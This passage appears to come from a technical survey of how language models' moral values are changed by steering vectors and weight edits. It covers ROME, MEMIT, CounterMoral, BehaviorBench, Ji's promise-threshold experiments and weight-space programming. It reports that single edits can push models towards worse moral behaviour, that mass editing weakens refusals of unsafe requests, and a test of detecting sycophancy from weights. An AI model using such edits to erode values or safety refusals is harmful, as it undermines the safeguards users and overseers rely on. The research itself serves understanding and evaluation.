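| Model | Neither | Prompt only | Vector only | Prompt and vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.8 | 67.4 | 62.4 | 69.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.9 | 72.1 | 66.1 | 75.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 61.6 | 60.5 | 66.2 | 72.6 |

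Adding the vector to a prompt that names the relevant values made a statistically significant difference only in Phi. With the vector added, Qwen got 77 scenarios right that it had got wrong with the prompt alone, but got 59 wrong that it had got right.

Mittal and colleagues told the judge to assess what an answer does and ignore its stated intentions. Some improvements meet that standard. In a scenario about a tight deadline, the answer with the prompt alone mentioned competence but did nothing about it, while the steered answer proposed checking the team for missing skills. Other improvements look more like an added remark about the value. When an employee asked how to exploit clients' data for profit, both answers refused, but the steered one also suggested thinking innovatively about legal ways to make money, so it counted as following innovation. In all three models, the vector recovered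 innovation more often than any other value. These examples show the model addressing an additional value, but not a change in how it weighs innovation against privacy.

### Step size, side effects and persistence

All of these results depend on the size of the step the researchers chose. Han and colleagues used the largest step that lowered the MMLU score by less than five points, so their figures partly reflect how large a drop they would accept. In Qwen, the best multiple of Mittal and colleagues' combined vector was 4 with a neutral prompt and 24 with a prompt that named the values. In Mistral, the best multiples were 8 and 6, and a multiple of 12 cut compliance to 36 per cent. An experiment may therefore find no effect because its step was too small for the prompt, or a large effect because the step pushed the model far outside its normal range.

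Steering towards one value also shifts others. Abootorabi and colleagues steered towards each of 20 values in turn and measured the effect on the other 19. With vectors based on contrasting activations, values that Schwartz's theory treats as compatible with the target tended to gain and opposing values tended to lose, after allowing for how strong each vector was and how easily each value shifted. With vectors tuned to produce the desired answers, the effects on other values had little relation to the theory. Some spillover is reasonable, since people who become more benevolent usually also care more about strangers. But spillover can also contradict the theory. At layer 15 of Llama-2, Jin and colleagues found similar directions for security and self-direction, which the theory treats as opposed, so steering towards one might strengthen both.

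Steering lasts only while the software keeps adding the vector. After that, the model behaves as it did before, except that steered text already in the conversation may still influence it. An engineer could build a constant step into the weights permanently by adding εv to b₂, the constant added at the end of a layer's feed-forward computation. But this would shift the hidden state by the same amount for every text, with no gate to control when the step applies.

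## Rewriting one moral judgement in the weights

Changing W₂, the matrix beside b₂, can be more selective than adding a constant step, because what a matrix adds to the hidden state depends on its input. Locate-then-edit methods use this by choosing a layer, computing the input to its W₂ for one phrase, and altering the matrix so that its output changes for that phrase but stays almost the same for everything else.

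Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced the best-known of these methods, rank-one model editing (ROME), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They designed it to change facts a model has learned, such as which city the Space Needle is in. Ripa and Davies later tried it on moral judgements, for instance to make a model complete "Cheating on an exam illustrates" with "creativity" instead of "dishonesty".

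### A matrix as a memory

Meng and colleagues call the vector that W₂ receives, σ(W₁h + b₁), a key, k (not a head count here). They call the product W₂k a value, v. On this view W₂, written W below, is a memory that returns a value for every key. Editing a fact takes four steps.

1. Choose a layer. Causal tracing runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal. In the second, random noise blurs the vectors for "Space Needle", and "Seattle" becomes much less likely. The third run has the same noise but restores one hidden state from the first run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that hidden state carried the information. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, the hidden states that mattered most, apart from those just before the answer, were in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's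 name. The feed-forward parts contributed more there than attention did.
2. Find the key k*. The software puts 50 short random openings before the subject and averages the keys at its last token.
3. Find the value v*. A search looks for the vector that would make the model give the new answer if the layer returned it at that token. A penalty discourages changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that it still treats the Space Needle as a tower.
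4. Change W so that it returns v* for k*.

For moral judgements, Ripa and Davies treated the action as the subject, so the key for "Cheating on an exam illustrates" comes from the last token of "Cheating on an exam". They skipped the tracing and used the default layer in their software.

### Deriving the edit

Let the columns of K be the keys the layer already handles and the columns of V their values. The derivation assumes that W fits these pairs as closely as a matrix can, in the sense that it minimises the squared error ‖WK − V‖². At the minimum the derivative is zero, which gives:

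WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

The new matrix W′ should minimise the same error, but on the condition that W′k* = v*. The standard way to impose a condition like this is to introduce an extra unknown vector Λ, known as a Lagrange multiplier, and look for the point where the derivative of the following expression is zero:

½‖W′K − V‖² − Λᵀ(W′k* − v*)

Setting the derivative with respect to W′ to zero gives:

W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ

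Subtracting the first equation from this one removes V. With C = KKᵀ, what remains is:

(W′ − W)C = Λk*ᵀ

C is symmetric, so multiplying both sides on the right by its inverse gives the edit:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

To find Λ, apply both sides to k* and use the condition. This gives Wk* + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* = v*. Since (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* is a single number, we can divide by it:

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

As a check, W′k* = Wk* + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* = Wk* + (v* − Wk*) = v*, as required.

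The edit adds a column vector times a row vector, which is a matrix of rank one. V has dropped out, so calculating the edit requires knowing C but not what the layer stores. Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text. C records which directions the existing keys use most, and C⁻¹ keeps the edit away from them. Suppose C is diagonal with entries 1 and 4, so that existing keys use their second number much more than their first. For a new key k* = (0.6, 0.8), C⁻¹k* is (0.6, 0.2), and the edit responds mainly to the first number. Because C is estimated from Wikipedia text, it gives no special protection to the model's other moral judgements.

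### What a paraphrase receives

For any other key k, the edit changes the output by Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk. As a share of the full change, this is:

s = (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

If C is the identity matrix and k* = (1, 0), a paraphrase with key (0.6, 0.8) has s = 0.6 and so receives 0.6 of the change. To see the effect on a verdict, suppose each value consists of two numbers, one for dishonesty and one for creativity, and W has rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 0). The new value for cheating is (0, 1), so Λ = (−1, 1), and W′ has rows (0, 0.5) and (1, 0).

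| Action | Key | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on an exam | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Copying a classmate's answers | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| Lying on a tax return | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |

For copying a classmate's answers, creativity now narrowly outweighs dishonesty. If that action had started from the same value but its key had given s = 0.4, the result would have been (0.6, 0.4), and dishonesty would still have outweighed creativity. A small difference between keys can therefore determine whether an edit appears to generalise.

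The share s measures how similar two keys are at one token, which may differ from how similar the acts are. "Cheating at cards" could have a key closer to "cheating on an exam" than "copying a classmate's answers" does, because both contain "cheating". s also determines both generality and locality. An engineer would want it near 1 for every description of the same act and near 0 for everything else, but can't set the two separately with this formula.

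Rank-one editing is also poorly suited to moving a threshold. In the promise unit, r is one of the numbers in the key, and it is above zero if the promise must be kept. It is 0 when breaking the promise would help three more people than keeping it, and also 0 when it would help ten more. Raising the threshold from three to five should change the verdict in the first case but not the second. Since r is the same in both, no change to how W uses r could have that effect. The threshold is in b₁, which ROME does not change. An engineer who used ROME on the case of Mara and the four hikers would attach a new verdict to a description of that case without changing the threshold.

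### Many edits at once

ROME makes one edit at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), a follow-up by the same group, introduced MEMIT, which handles about a hundred times as many edits as earlier methods and spreads the change over several layers. If K₁ and V₁ hold the new keys and values and K₀ holds a sample of existing keys, the change at a layer is:

Δ = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(K₁K₁ᵀ + λK₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹

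The number λ sets how strongly the update protects existing outputs. For a single edit at a single layer, the update is the rank-one formula with λ added to the denominator of Λ, so the output moves only part of the way to v*.

*AlphaEdit* (2024) adds a projection P that maps every protected key k to zero. The edit becomes ΔP instead of Δ, so ΔPk is zero however large Δ is. In the table above, protecting the key for lying on a tax return would mean that edits could depend only on a key's first number. But real keys spread at least slightly in nearly every direction, so the method has to treat directions in which existing keys have little spread as if they had none.

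*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) repeated the original experiments. After 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, 99 per cent of the edits had worked, and the model also gave the edited answer to 93 per cent of paraphrased prompts. But the score for leaving related facts unchanged had dropped from 89 to 69 per cent. Large-scale editing also weakened the model's general abilities and its refusals of unsafe requests. Performance held up to about 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000. A developer revising a principle by rewriting its verdicts one at a time could easily need more edits than that.

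### Whether the edited layer held the fact

Causal tracing points to the middle layers, and ROME works well there, which suggests that ROME overwrites a fact where the model stores it. Meng and colleagues found that tracing and editing results agreed on average across many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared them one fact at a time, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could already complete correctly.

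Edits did not succeed best at the layers where tracing found the fact, though they should have if editing worked by overwriting. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in ROME's success, the tracing result alone explained 1.6 per cent, and the two together explained 94.8 per cent. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing placed there. Hase and colleagues got similar results with MEMIT and fine-tuning, and when they erased or strengthened a fact instead of replacing it. Across all these variants, tracing explained at most 3.2 per cent of the variation beyond what the choice of layer explained.

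Their suggested explanation is that many layers could hold a given fact, and that an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. This is plausible because every layer adds its result to the same running total, so one large addition can outweigh several smaller ones. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence of where a model stores a moral judgement. The old judgement may also remain in the weights, overridden by a stronger new one.

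### CounterMoral

Ripa and Davies built CounterMoral to test whether methods for editing facts also work on moral judgements. It has about 1,200 edits, 300 each for deontology, care ethics, virtue ethics and utilitarianism. GPT-4 wrote them by listing 30 broad actions per framework, such as keeping promises, and expanding each into ten specific ones. Each edit consists of an action, a verb phrase (the relation), the usual judgement and an unusual judgement to replace it. Ten test prompts reword the action, ten reword the relation, and ten describe other acts that still deserve the original judgement.

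Some of the edits are undemanding. One replaces "biodiversity" with "tourism" as the thing that funding wildlife conservation protects, though it could easily protect both. In care ethics and virtue ethics, GPT-2 XL gave the usual and unusual judgements similar probabilities before any editing, so there was little to overturn.

The main tests used GPT-2 XL. The table gives average scores over the 1,200 specific actions, where 1 means the new judgement always became the model's top prediction. SERAC and IKE leave the original weights unchanged. SERAC supplies the edit from a separate memory, and IKE supplies it in the prompt. Fine-tuning here means further training of a single layer.

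| Method | Edited sentence | Reworded action | Reworded relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| ROME | 1.0 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| SERAC | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| IKE | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| LoRA | 1.0 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

ROME succeeds on the edited sentence and usually still works when the wording changes from "is seen as" to "is considered". It mostly fails when "Stealing from a store" becomes "Shoplifting from a retail outlet". LoRA handles both kinds of rewording well.

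Ripa and Davies infer from LoRA's success that a network may encode moral reasoning differently from facts, with moral reasoning spread across more of the parameters. If so, a principle would be much harder to edit than a fact.

### Diffuse morality or a missing key

Ripa and Davies mention a simpler explanation for ROME's low score on reworded actions. ROME attaches the new judgement to a key computed from "Stealing from a store". A prompt about shoplifting from a retail outlet doesn't contain that phrase, so it produces a different key and receives only part of the change.

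Tests on facts rarely create this problem. Meng and colleagues' paraphrases reword the relation but keep the subject's name, and Hase and colleagues also always kept the subject's exact wording. These tests are comparable to the moral test that reworded the relation, where ROME scored 0.79, rather than the one that reworded the action. In the same model, ROME succeeded on 96 per cent of factual paraphrases, but the standard was easier because the new answer only had to be more probable than the old one. The gap between facts and morality is therefore much smaller than comparing 0.27 with 0.96 would suggest, and the different standards may account for part of it.

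Other results in the same study also support the missing key as the explanation. MEMIT spreads the edit over several layers but still takes its keys from the action, and it scored 0.26 on reworded actions, almost the same as ROME. It should have done better if ROME failed because moral judgements are spread over many layers, although MEMIT made 300 edits at once, which may have lowered its score. ROME's scores on reworded actions were also low in all four frameworks, between 0.23 and 0.30, as one would expect if the cause were the editing method and not the moral content.

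LoRA's high scores don't establish where the model stores moral judgements. A LoRA adapter can learn to respond to many features of a prompt rather than to one key, so it could generalise better even if the original judgement was stored in a single layer. Hase and colleagues' results show that the best place to make an edit can differ from the place where tracing finds the information.

Two experiments could separate the explanations. One would edit facts and then reword the subject, for example by replacing "the Eiffel Tower" with "the iron tower built for the 1889 world's fair in Paris". If ROME did as badly on reworded facts as on shoplifting, its failure would not be specific to morality. The other would compute s for every reworded action and check whether it predicts which ones take on the new judgement. The value of s might also explain why ROME did better on reworded actions in Llama-2-7B,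 where it scored 0.47 on the broad actions, than in GPT-2 XL, where it scored 0.30. A larger model may assign more similar keys to different descriptions of the same act.

Even the 0.79 for reworded relations may overstate how well ROME works. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, tested models edited with MEMIT on prompts that kept the edited subject but changed the relation. In 70 to 75 per cent of cases, the models gave the new answer a higher probability than the correct one. When the prompts kept the relation but changed the subject, this happened in only 18 to 21 per cent. The models had largely learned to produce the new answer whenever the subject came up. A model with this fault would pass every test that rewords the relation. After the edit about cheating, it might also give "creativity" as the usual penalty for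 cheating on an exam, and CounterMoral has no prompts that would reveal this.

Ye and colleagues attribute the fault to the same problem that arose when the thousand verdicts about promises fitted three rules. An edit specifies the output for only one sentence, so even more models fit it. Which of these models results depends on the editing method, and it may not be the one the engineer intended.

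Edits also work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" require two separate edits. Similarly, a model edited to complete "Cheating on an exam illustrates" with "creativity" might still name cheating on an exam when asked for an example of dishonesty.

Results from GPT-2 XL may not carry over to current models. When Ye and colleagues applied the older editing methods to recent chat models and asked questions in an ordinary conversation, the models often combined the edited fact with other learned facts to answer complex questions correctly. An edited moral judgement might therefore have more consequences in a model that reasons before answering than in one that only completes a sentence.

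### Single edits with wide effects

Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, found that editing a model's response to one case can change its responses to many others. Their benchmark, BehaviorBench, has 1,001 scenarios from ten existing sets of moral questions. They edited a model's judgement of an act in 800 of these, and what the model says it would do in the other 201. In one of the 201, a student discussing a group project with classmates can either share the credit or exaggerate the student's own part.

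Huang and colleagues edited models towards both better and worse behaviour. ROME and a form of fine-tuning usually produced the intended answer in the edited scenario. The researchers then made a single edit and measured the model's moral accuracy, the share of its answers that matched the benchmark's labels, on whole sets of scenarios. Accuracy shifted in the direction of the edit across several models and levels of difficulty. The models were more sensitive to edits on questions about justice and virtue than on questions about duties. Companies don't release the weights of their proprietary models, so for those models they could only put the edit in the prompt. Harmful edits of this kind generally had less effect on newer models.

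These shifts are a failure of locality under Huang and colleagues' own definition of editing, which requires the model's output to stay the same for every input outside the edit. Huang and colleagues nevertheless present the broad change as a capability of the method, and warn that it could be misused.

A change in accuracy on other acts doesn't show that the edit changed a principle. In a judgement edit, the old and new answers are opposite judgements, and the same two answers are available for every other act. If the edit makes one of them more likely everywhere, accuracy changes everywhere. The sets have balanced labels, so a model that called every act acceptable would get about half the answers right. A fall to 50 per cent could therefore come from a model that gives the same answer every time, whereas a score far below 50 would mean that the model was reversing its judgements. Reporting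 accuracy separately for acceptable and unacceptable acts would show which had happened.

Accuracy on the hardest scenarios is also difficult to interpret because the labels are disputable. In one scenario, the family of a terminally ill patient who can no longer speak asks a doctor to end the patient's life, and the benchmark counts refusing as the good action. An edit that moves a model away from this answer lowers its accuracy, but many people would not think the model had become morally worse.

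### Measuring spillover

CounterMoral appears to show the opposite, that edits barely affect other judgements. Ripa and Davies started with the standard locality measure, which checks whether the model still gives the same output on the ten prompts about other acts. Every method got an identical score, so they switched to the change in a probability:

|p′(y) − p(y)|

p(y) is the probability of judgement y before the edit, and p′(y) is its probability afterwards. The average was 0.0004 for ROME and 0.0009 for LoRA.

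This measure can easily miss a large change. Suppose y is "irresponsibility", and the model gives it a probability of 0.002 before the edit and 0.001 afterwards. The score is 0.001, which looks excellent, but the new judgement, "autonomy", might have risen from almost nothing to 0.3 on the same prompt and become the most likely answer. If y's probability starts very low, it can only fall slightly. In care ethics, all five methods scored 0.0000, including the one that puts the edit directly in the prompt, which suggests that the measure had little to detect. Ripa and Davies acknowledge that their test of locality is limited.

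Tests on facts have similar weaknesses, which Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, examined in detail. They identify three problems with checking an edited model against a list of correct answers:

- The model may never have known the answer. On 2,000 standard test questions, Llama-3-8B's own answers agreed with the list only 33 per cent of the time.
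- A correct answer can take many forms, such as "MIT" and "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Even where the model's answers agreed with the list in meaning, they matched its exact wording in only 0.5 per cent of cases.
- Some measures supply the beginning of the correct answer and test whether the model predicts the rest. After "Massachusetts", a model will often predict "Institute" whatever the question was. Where its own answers disagreed with the list, Llama still got 37.6 per cent of the tokens right in this way.

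Yes-or-no scoring makes matters worse, since it ignores any change too small to reverse the result. Liu and colleagues therefore compare the edited model with the original one and not with a list. One of their measures takes the k most likely next tokens at the end of a question, before and after the edit, and computes the share that appear in both sets:

overlap = |S ∩ S′| / k

If four of the five most likely tokens are the same, the overlap is 80 per cent.

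Editing methods are often judged by how often the model still prefers the old answer to the new one on questions about other subjects. After 2,000 factual edits to Llama-3-8B with MEMIT, this measure fell only from 89.3 to 87.7 per cent, but the most likely next token changed on 23 per cent of the same questions. Weakening the protection of existing knowledge by a factor of 10,000, from the strongest setting to the weakest, lowered the measure by less than three percentage points, while the share of questions on which the most likely token stayed the same fell from 95 to 74 per cent. AlphaEdit and MEMIT scored similarly on the common measure, at 87.2 and 87.7 per cent, but AlphaEdit changed the most likely token on 29 per cent of questions, compared with 23 per cent for MEMIT.

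These figures come from thousands of factual edits, so they don't indicate how far one moral edit spreads, but they help explain how CounterMoral and BehaviorBench could disagree. CounterMoral measures the probability of one word, which can stay close to zero while the rest of the model's predictions change. BehaviorBench scores the answers to other moral questions, so it detects any change that reverses them. The choice of measure also matters within BehaviorBench. In its tests of side effects, edits that shifted moral accuracy moved Llama-3-8B's scores on general knowledge and reasoning by no more than 1.2 percentage points, so someone who checked only those scores would have concluded that the edits were local.

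The two studies also used different models and different kinds of edit. "Creativity" is an unlikely answer to most moral questions, so it has less opportunity to spread than a judgement that could apply to any act. To find out how much of the disagreement comes from measurement, researchers would have to make the same edits in the same model and apply both measures, along with the overlap, to the same set of other acts.

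## What an edit to a principle should change and what it should leave alone

Even a perfect measure of spillover would show only which answers an edit had changed, and someone would still have to decide which of them should have changed. Suppose an engineer edits a bus company's AI assistant to follow the principle "never reveal a user's secret". A driver tells the assistant in confidence that he has started having blackouts. The next day, the depot manager asks the same assistant to plan the school run with that driver driving the bus.

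The assistant could plan the route and keep quiet. It could also suggest another driver without giving a reason, press the driver to come forward, or tell the manager. The wording favours silence, but if the engineer chose it after a leak of home addresses, they probably never considered children on a bus. The wording also leaves open whether the assistant may lie if the manager asks about the driver's health, and whether it should now disapprove of a doctor who reports such a patient. If it does disapprove, whether the edit shows good generality or poor locality depends on how the request is read.

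### Twelve problems with editing beliefs

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues argued in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) that edits to facts raise a similar difficulty. They treat model editing as belief revision, the philosophical question of how a rational person should adjust their other beliefs after learning something new. The first five of their twelve problems concern what an edited model ought to do, the next three concern building tests, and the last four concern the assumption that a language model has editable beliefs. The table's examples about facts are theirs, and the last column applies each problem to the secrecy principle.

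| Problem | With a fact | With the secrecy principle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Background beliefs | How far a green apple supports "all ravens are black" depends on how many things are still unseen | Whether silence is acceptable depends on how likely another blackout is |
| 2. Many possible worlds | If Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, are they American or Canadian? | Is the ban absolute, or does danger to others lift it? |
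| 3. Complete corrigibility | A model should accept any edit, but nobody knows what follows if the moon is made of cheese | Nobody has worked out a morality in which secrecy outranks life |
| 4. Missing context | "The Space Needle is in London" arrives without a source | The model doesn't learn who wants the rule, or why |
| 5. Coherence at all cost | Working out every consequence uses computation needed for other tasks | So does checking the rule against every other duty |
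| 6. Consequences are hard to label | How likely is a newly discovered vertebrate to be venomous? | People disagree about the driver |
| 7. Vague claims | "Half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck" | What counts as a secret, or as revealing one? |
| 8. Correcting errors | Most tests replace true answers with false ones instead of fixing mistakes | Someone must first decide which verdicts are mistakes |
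| 9. Agent or simulator | A model may express the beliefs of whichever author it imitates | The edit may make one character discreet and not another |
| 10. Agent or database | A store of facts has no aim of being consistent | A store of opinions can hold both "never tell" and "always warn" |
| 11. No learned way to update | A few training steps on one sentence resemble word prediction, not belief revision | The same is true of a sentence about secrets |
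| 12. Degrees of confidence | A model can express 80 per cent confidence in its probabilities or in its words | A principle also has a weight, which is not a degree of confidence |

In the raven puzzle, "all ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black is not a raven", so a green apple counts slightly in its favour. If the apple were the last unseen object, it would settle the question, but among billions of unseen objects it counts for almost nothing. Two people who disagree about how many objects remain unseen can therefore draw different conclusions from the same apple without either being irrational. Similarly, two models could follow the same secrecy principle, with the same exception for serious danger, and treat the driver differently because one rates another blackout as unlikely. A tester who saw only the verdicts might wrongly conclude that one of the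 edits had failed.

Disagreement among the annotators who label the test cases is a bigger problem for principles than for facts. Hase and colleagues point out that when annotators fall into two camps, neither a majority vote nor an average represents them well. If half of them think the assistant must keep the driver's secret and half think it must warn the manager, an average label of 0.5 would train the model to do each half the time, which neither camp wants.

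A reliable source makes the claim in a factual edit more likely to be true, but the source of an edit to a principle may have the authority to set that principle. One depot can forbid its assistant to discuss drivers' health with managers while another requires it, and neither is mistaken about any fact.

A model's output makes it easy to confuse its confidence in a principle with the weight it gives that principle against other considerations. Someone who is 80 per cent sure that secrets must never be revealed doubts the rule, while someone else may be certain that secrecy always counts and equally certain that enough danger outweighs it. A model that keeps quiet with a probability of 0.8 could be in either state, and an edit that raises the probability to 0.95 could be changing either the confidence or the weight.

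### Why facts have a standard that principles lack

To get a test with right answers, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world. They took people, schools and occupations from the database Wikidata, made some properties depend on others, and generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences. A transformer with 83 million parameters memorised more than 90 per cent of the 100,000 facts in this text. They fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences, as a stand-in for an ideally rational reader. If a question has K possible answers, and the text gives answer o in n of N sentences, the Bayesian model assigns it the probability:

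p(o) = (1 + n) / (K + N)

An edit counts as extra sentences, either 1,000 of them or just enough to make the new answer at least 95 per cent probable. The effect then carries over to whatever depends on the edited fact:

p(occupation) = Σ p(occupation | school) × p(school)

Suppose 70 per cent of one university's graduates are politicians and 10 per cent of another's are. If an edit makes it 95 per cent probable that a woman went to the first university rather than the second, the probability that she is a politician should be 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.67.

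Hase and colleagues edited a transformer with a rank-one LoRA, and it gave the new answer to the edited question every time. Its accuracy on facts about other people hardly changed. But when the edit should also have changed the answer to a dependent question, the model got that answer right only 1 per cent of the time. In one case, changing a woman's university should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model did not make the change. It also failed to treat the edited sentence as true when "is true" was added to the end. The model was small and had not learned the meaning of "and" or "not" even before the edit, so a larger one might do better.

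The Bayesian model gives an answer for the politician because the text fixes how many graduates of each university go into politics. No text could do the same for the bus driver, because counting how often people keep such secrets would describe what people do, not what the assistant should do. The usual argument for the Bayesian standard, that Bayesian reasoners do better at predictions such as bets on future events, also fails here because no event could show whether the assistant should keep quiet. Hase and colleagues include moral values among the beliefs that editing might one day control, but they don't propose a standard for them.

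Principles still need to be consistent with verdicts, but there is more than one way to resolve a conflict. If "never reveal a user's secret" implies an unacceptable verdict on the driver, an engineer can accept the verdict after all, add an exception, or drop the principle. The philosopher John Rawls described moral reasoning as this kind of mutual adjustment between principles and verdicts. An engineer who wants a single result therefore has to choose it and write down in advance which verdicts should change and which should stay.

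### An edit that swaps one question for another

In *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?*, Ji (2026) tests edits against written targets of this kind. In each case, a community group can run only one of two workshops, each of which helps a stated number of people, and the group may have promised to run one of them. The original models choose the promised workshop whenever the other one would help more people. Ji presents every case twice, swapping the labels A and B, and counts a choice only if the model picks the same workshop both times, so a model that always answers "B" gets no credit.

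The first experiment used 12 small networks with 48 hidden units each. A network receives the descriptions of the workshops, x, and a flag e for the question. The flag has three entries, one of which is 1 while the others are 0. The network's scores for A and B are:

f = V tanh(Wx + Ue + a) + c

Multiplying U by the flag selects one of U's three columns, which correspond to the questions "Which option should the group choose?", "Which option keeps the promise?" and "Which option helps more people?". The edit replaced the column for choosing with a copy of the column for helping more people, so the network then did exactly the same calculation for both questions.

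After the edit, the models chose the larger group in 100 per cent of conflicts, up from 0. They still answered both factual questions perfectly, and they still chose correctly when keeping the promise and helping the larger group meant picking the same workshop. Random changes of the same size to the same column produced the new choice in only 0.28 per cent of conflicts. Anyone who judged the edit only by its success and side effects would have called it flawless.

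Ji calls this task substitution, because the model now answers a different question. To expose it, Ji scored the same answers against the promise principle from Mara's case, under which the model should keep a promise if the alternative helps one or two more people and break it if the alternative helps at least three more. The edited models correctly broke the promise whenever the alternative helped at least three more people, but the share of promises they kept when it helped only one or two more fell from 100 per cent to 0. In one recorded case, a model abandoned a promised workshop for four people in favour of one for five.

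The edit was not aimed at this second target, and a utilitarian could say that asking which option helps more people is how one ought to choose, so the result doesn't show that the edit failed to install a principle. A test containing only large gaps can't distinguish a utilitarian rule from a promise rule with a threshold, and an engineer who uses such a test can run into the rule-following problem by accident.

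### Moving a threshold

Ji's second experiment tried to change the threshold itself. It distinguishes ordinary promises from formal pledges. A small transformer reads the descriptions and works out, for each workshop, the type of commitment p and the number of people helped n. A separate component, the readout, then gives the workshop a score:

score = n + w_p

The weight w_p is 0 if there is no commitment. Fitting the readout to the training data set it to about 12.04 for an ordinary promise and 24.07 for a formal pledge. The edit lowered these two values to 2.5 and 4.5 and changed nothing else.

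An ordinary promise to hold a workshop for three people might conflict with holding another workshop that would help six. Before the edit, the promised workshop scores 3 + 12.04 = 15.04 and beats 6. After the edit, it scores 3 + 2.5 = 5.5 and loses, though it would still beat a workshop for five. A formal pledge to help three people scores 7.5 after the edit, so it beats a workshop for six but not one for eight. One of Ji's trained models made all four of these choices after the edit.

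With a weight of 2.5, helping at least three more people outweighs keeping a promise, so this edit wrote the promise principle into the network. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the models made the target choice in both orders, averaged over six training runs. "Keep" means choosing the workshop with the commitment, and "switch" means choosing the larger workshop.

| Edit | Promise, gap 1–2: keep | Promise, gap 3–6: switch | Pledge, gap 1–4: keep | Pledge, gap 5–6: switch |
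|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7 | 8.3 | 100 | 0 |
| Promise lowered to 2.5 | 91.7 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Pledge lowered to 4.5 as well | 91.7 | 100 | 100 | 83.3 |
| Task substitution | 0 | 100 | 16.7 | 83.3 |
| Random, same size | 56.7 | 47.5 | 97.9 | 6.7 |

Changing only the promise weight left the pledges as they were, while changing both weights moved both thresholds without losing any small-gap commitments. Task substitution did equally well on the large gaps but broke nearly all the commitments it should have kept. The 83.3 per cent reflects reading errors. Two of the six models sometimes mistook a room number for the number of people, and every wrong answer on the large-gap pledges involved a miscount of the people in a workshop.

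The edit also changed what happens when one workshop carries a pledge and the other a promise, because the same two weights decide those cases. The weights used to differ by 12.03, so the model chose the promised workshop only if it helped at least 13 more people. Now they differ by 2, so three more people are enough. Two more produce a tie, which the software resolves in favour of whichever option comes first, and Ji found 36 pairs in which the model's choice depended on the order for this reason. The thresholds of three and five people apply only when the other workshop has no commitment. An engineer who cared about conflicts between commitments would have to set a third threshold, and two weights can't set it independently of the other two.

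All this was possible because the architecture made the trade-off explicit. Ji chose the formula n + w_p, trained the reader to output the quantities that go into it, and knew which two numbers to change. No choice of weights could make the readout follow a rival rule such as "at least four times as many", because the formula only compares a difference with a constant. The network meets the requirements for an explicit principle because Ji built one into it. The six runs share the same fitted readout and differ only in the reader, so they don't show that six models learned such a trade-off independently.

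An earlier pilot by Ji used a network with 322 weights and no such formula. Ji trained two copies from the same starting point, one to keep promises and one to help the larger group, then shifted the first copy's weights part of the way towards the second's. At one distance, all 12 models switched to helping the larger group whenever the gap was four people, and none switched consistently at a smaller gap. They still got the facts right. So a threshold can appear in a network whose design has no place for one. But finding the direction of this shift required a second model that had already learned the other policy. An ordinary training step of the same size changed nearly every choice and cut the models' accuracy in identifying which workshop helps more people by 14.8 percentage points.

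### Language models that write weights

Ji's method is a form of weight-space programming, in which a language model examines another network's weights, reasons about what they compute, and writes new ones. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues introduced the term in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* on 2 November 2026. They reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could identify from a small network's raw weights which game it had learned to play, and could write a game-playing network from scratch in a single reply without running any code.

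Their best-known result is an edit to a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, which often repeats itself until it reaches the length limit. Astra, which could run Python and had a small number of test runs, found a direction that two layers add to the hidden state when the model is looping. It subtracted that direction by changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016 per cent of the total. The model's score rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent on a mathematics test and from 21 to 62 per cent on a test of following instructions. The edit did not teach it any mathematics. Maier (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Programming* that answers hitting the length limit fell from 93 to 33 per cent, and that Astra could barely improve another small model, Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops.

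Astra did less well in the experiment most relevant to values, where it had to tell which of two language models was sycophantic, meaning inclined to flatter users and agree with them. According to Maier, it failed all four times when it had only the weights. It succeeded all three times when it could also see the models' attention patterns on texts it chose, but it would have a one in eight chance of doing that by guessing.

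Other researchers quickly confirmed the main results. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute in London had Astra write three networks for the arcade game Breakout. The networks scored 514, 550 and 307, compared with the original 517. Takehi and colleagues' own trained network had scored 25, though Goworek and colleagues think better training would have raised this a great deal. Astra did equally well on mirrored and upside-down versions of the game that exist nowhere else, so it was not recalling a network it had seen.

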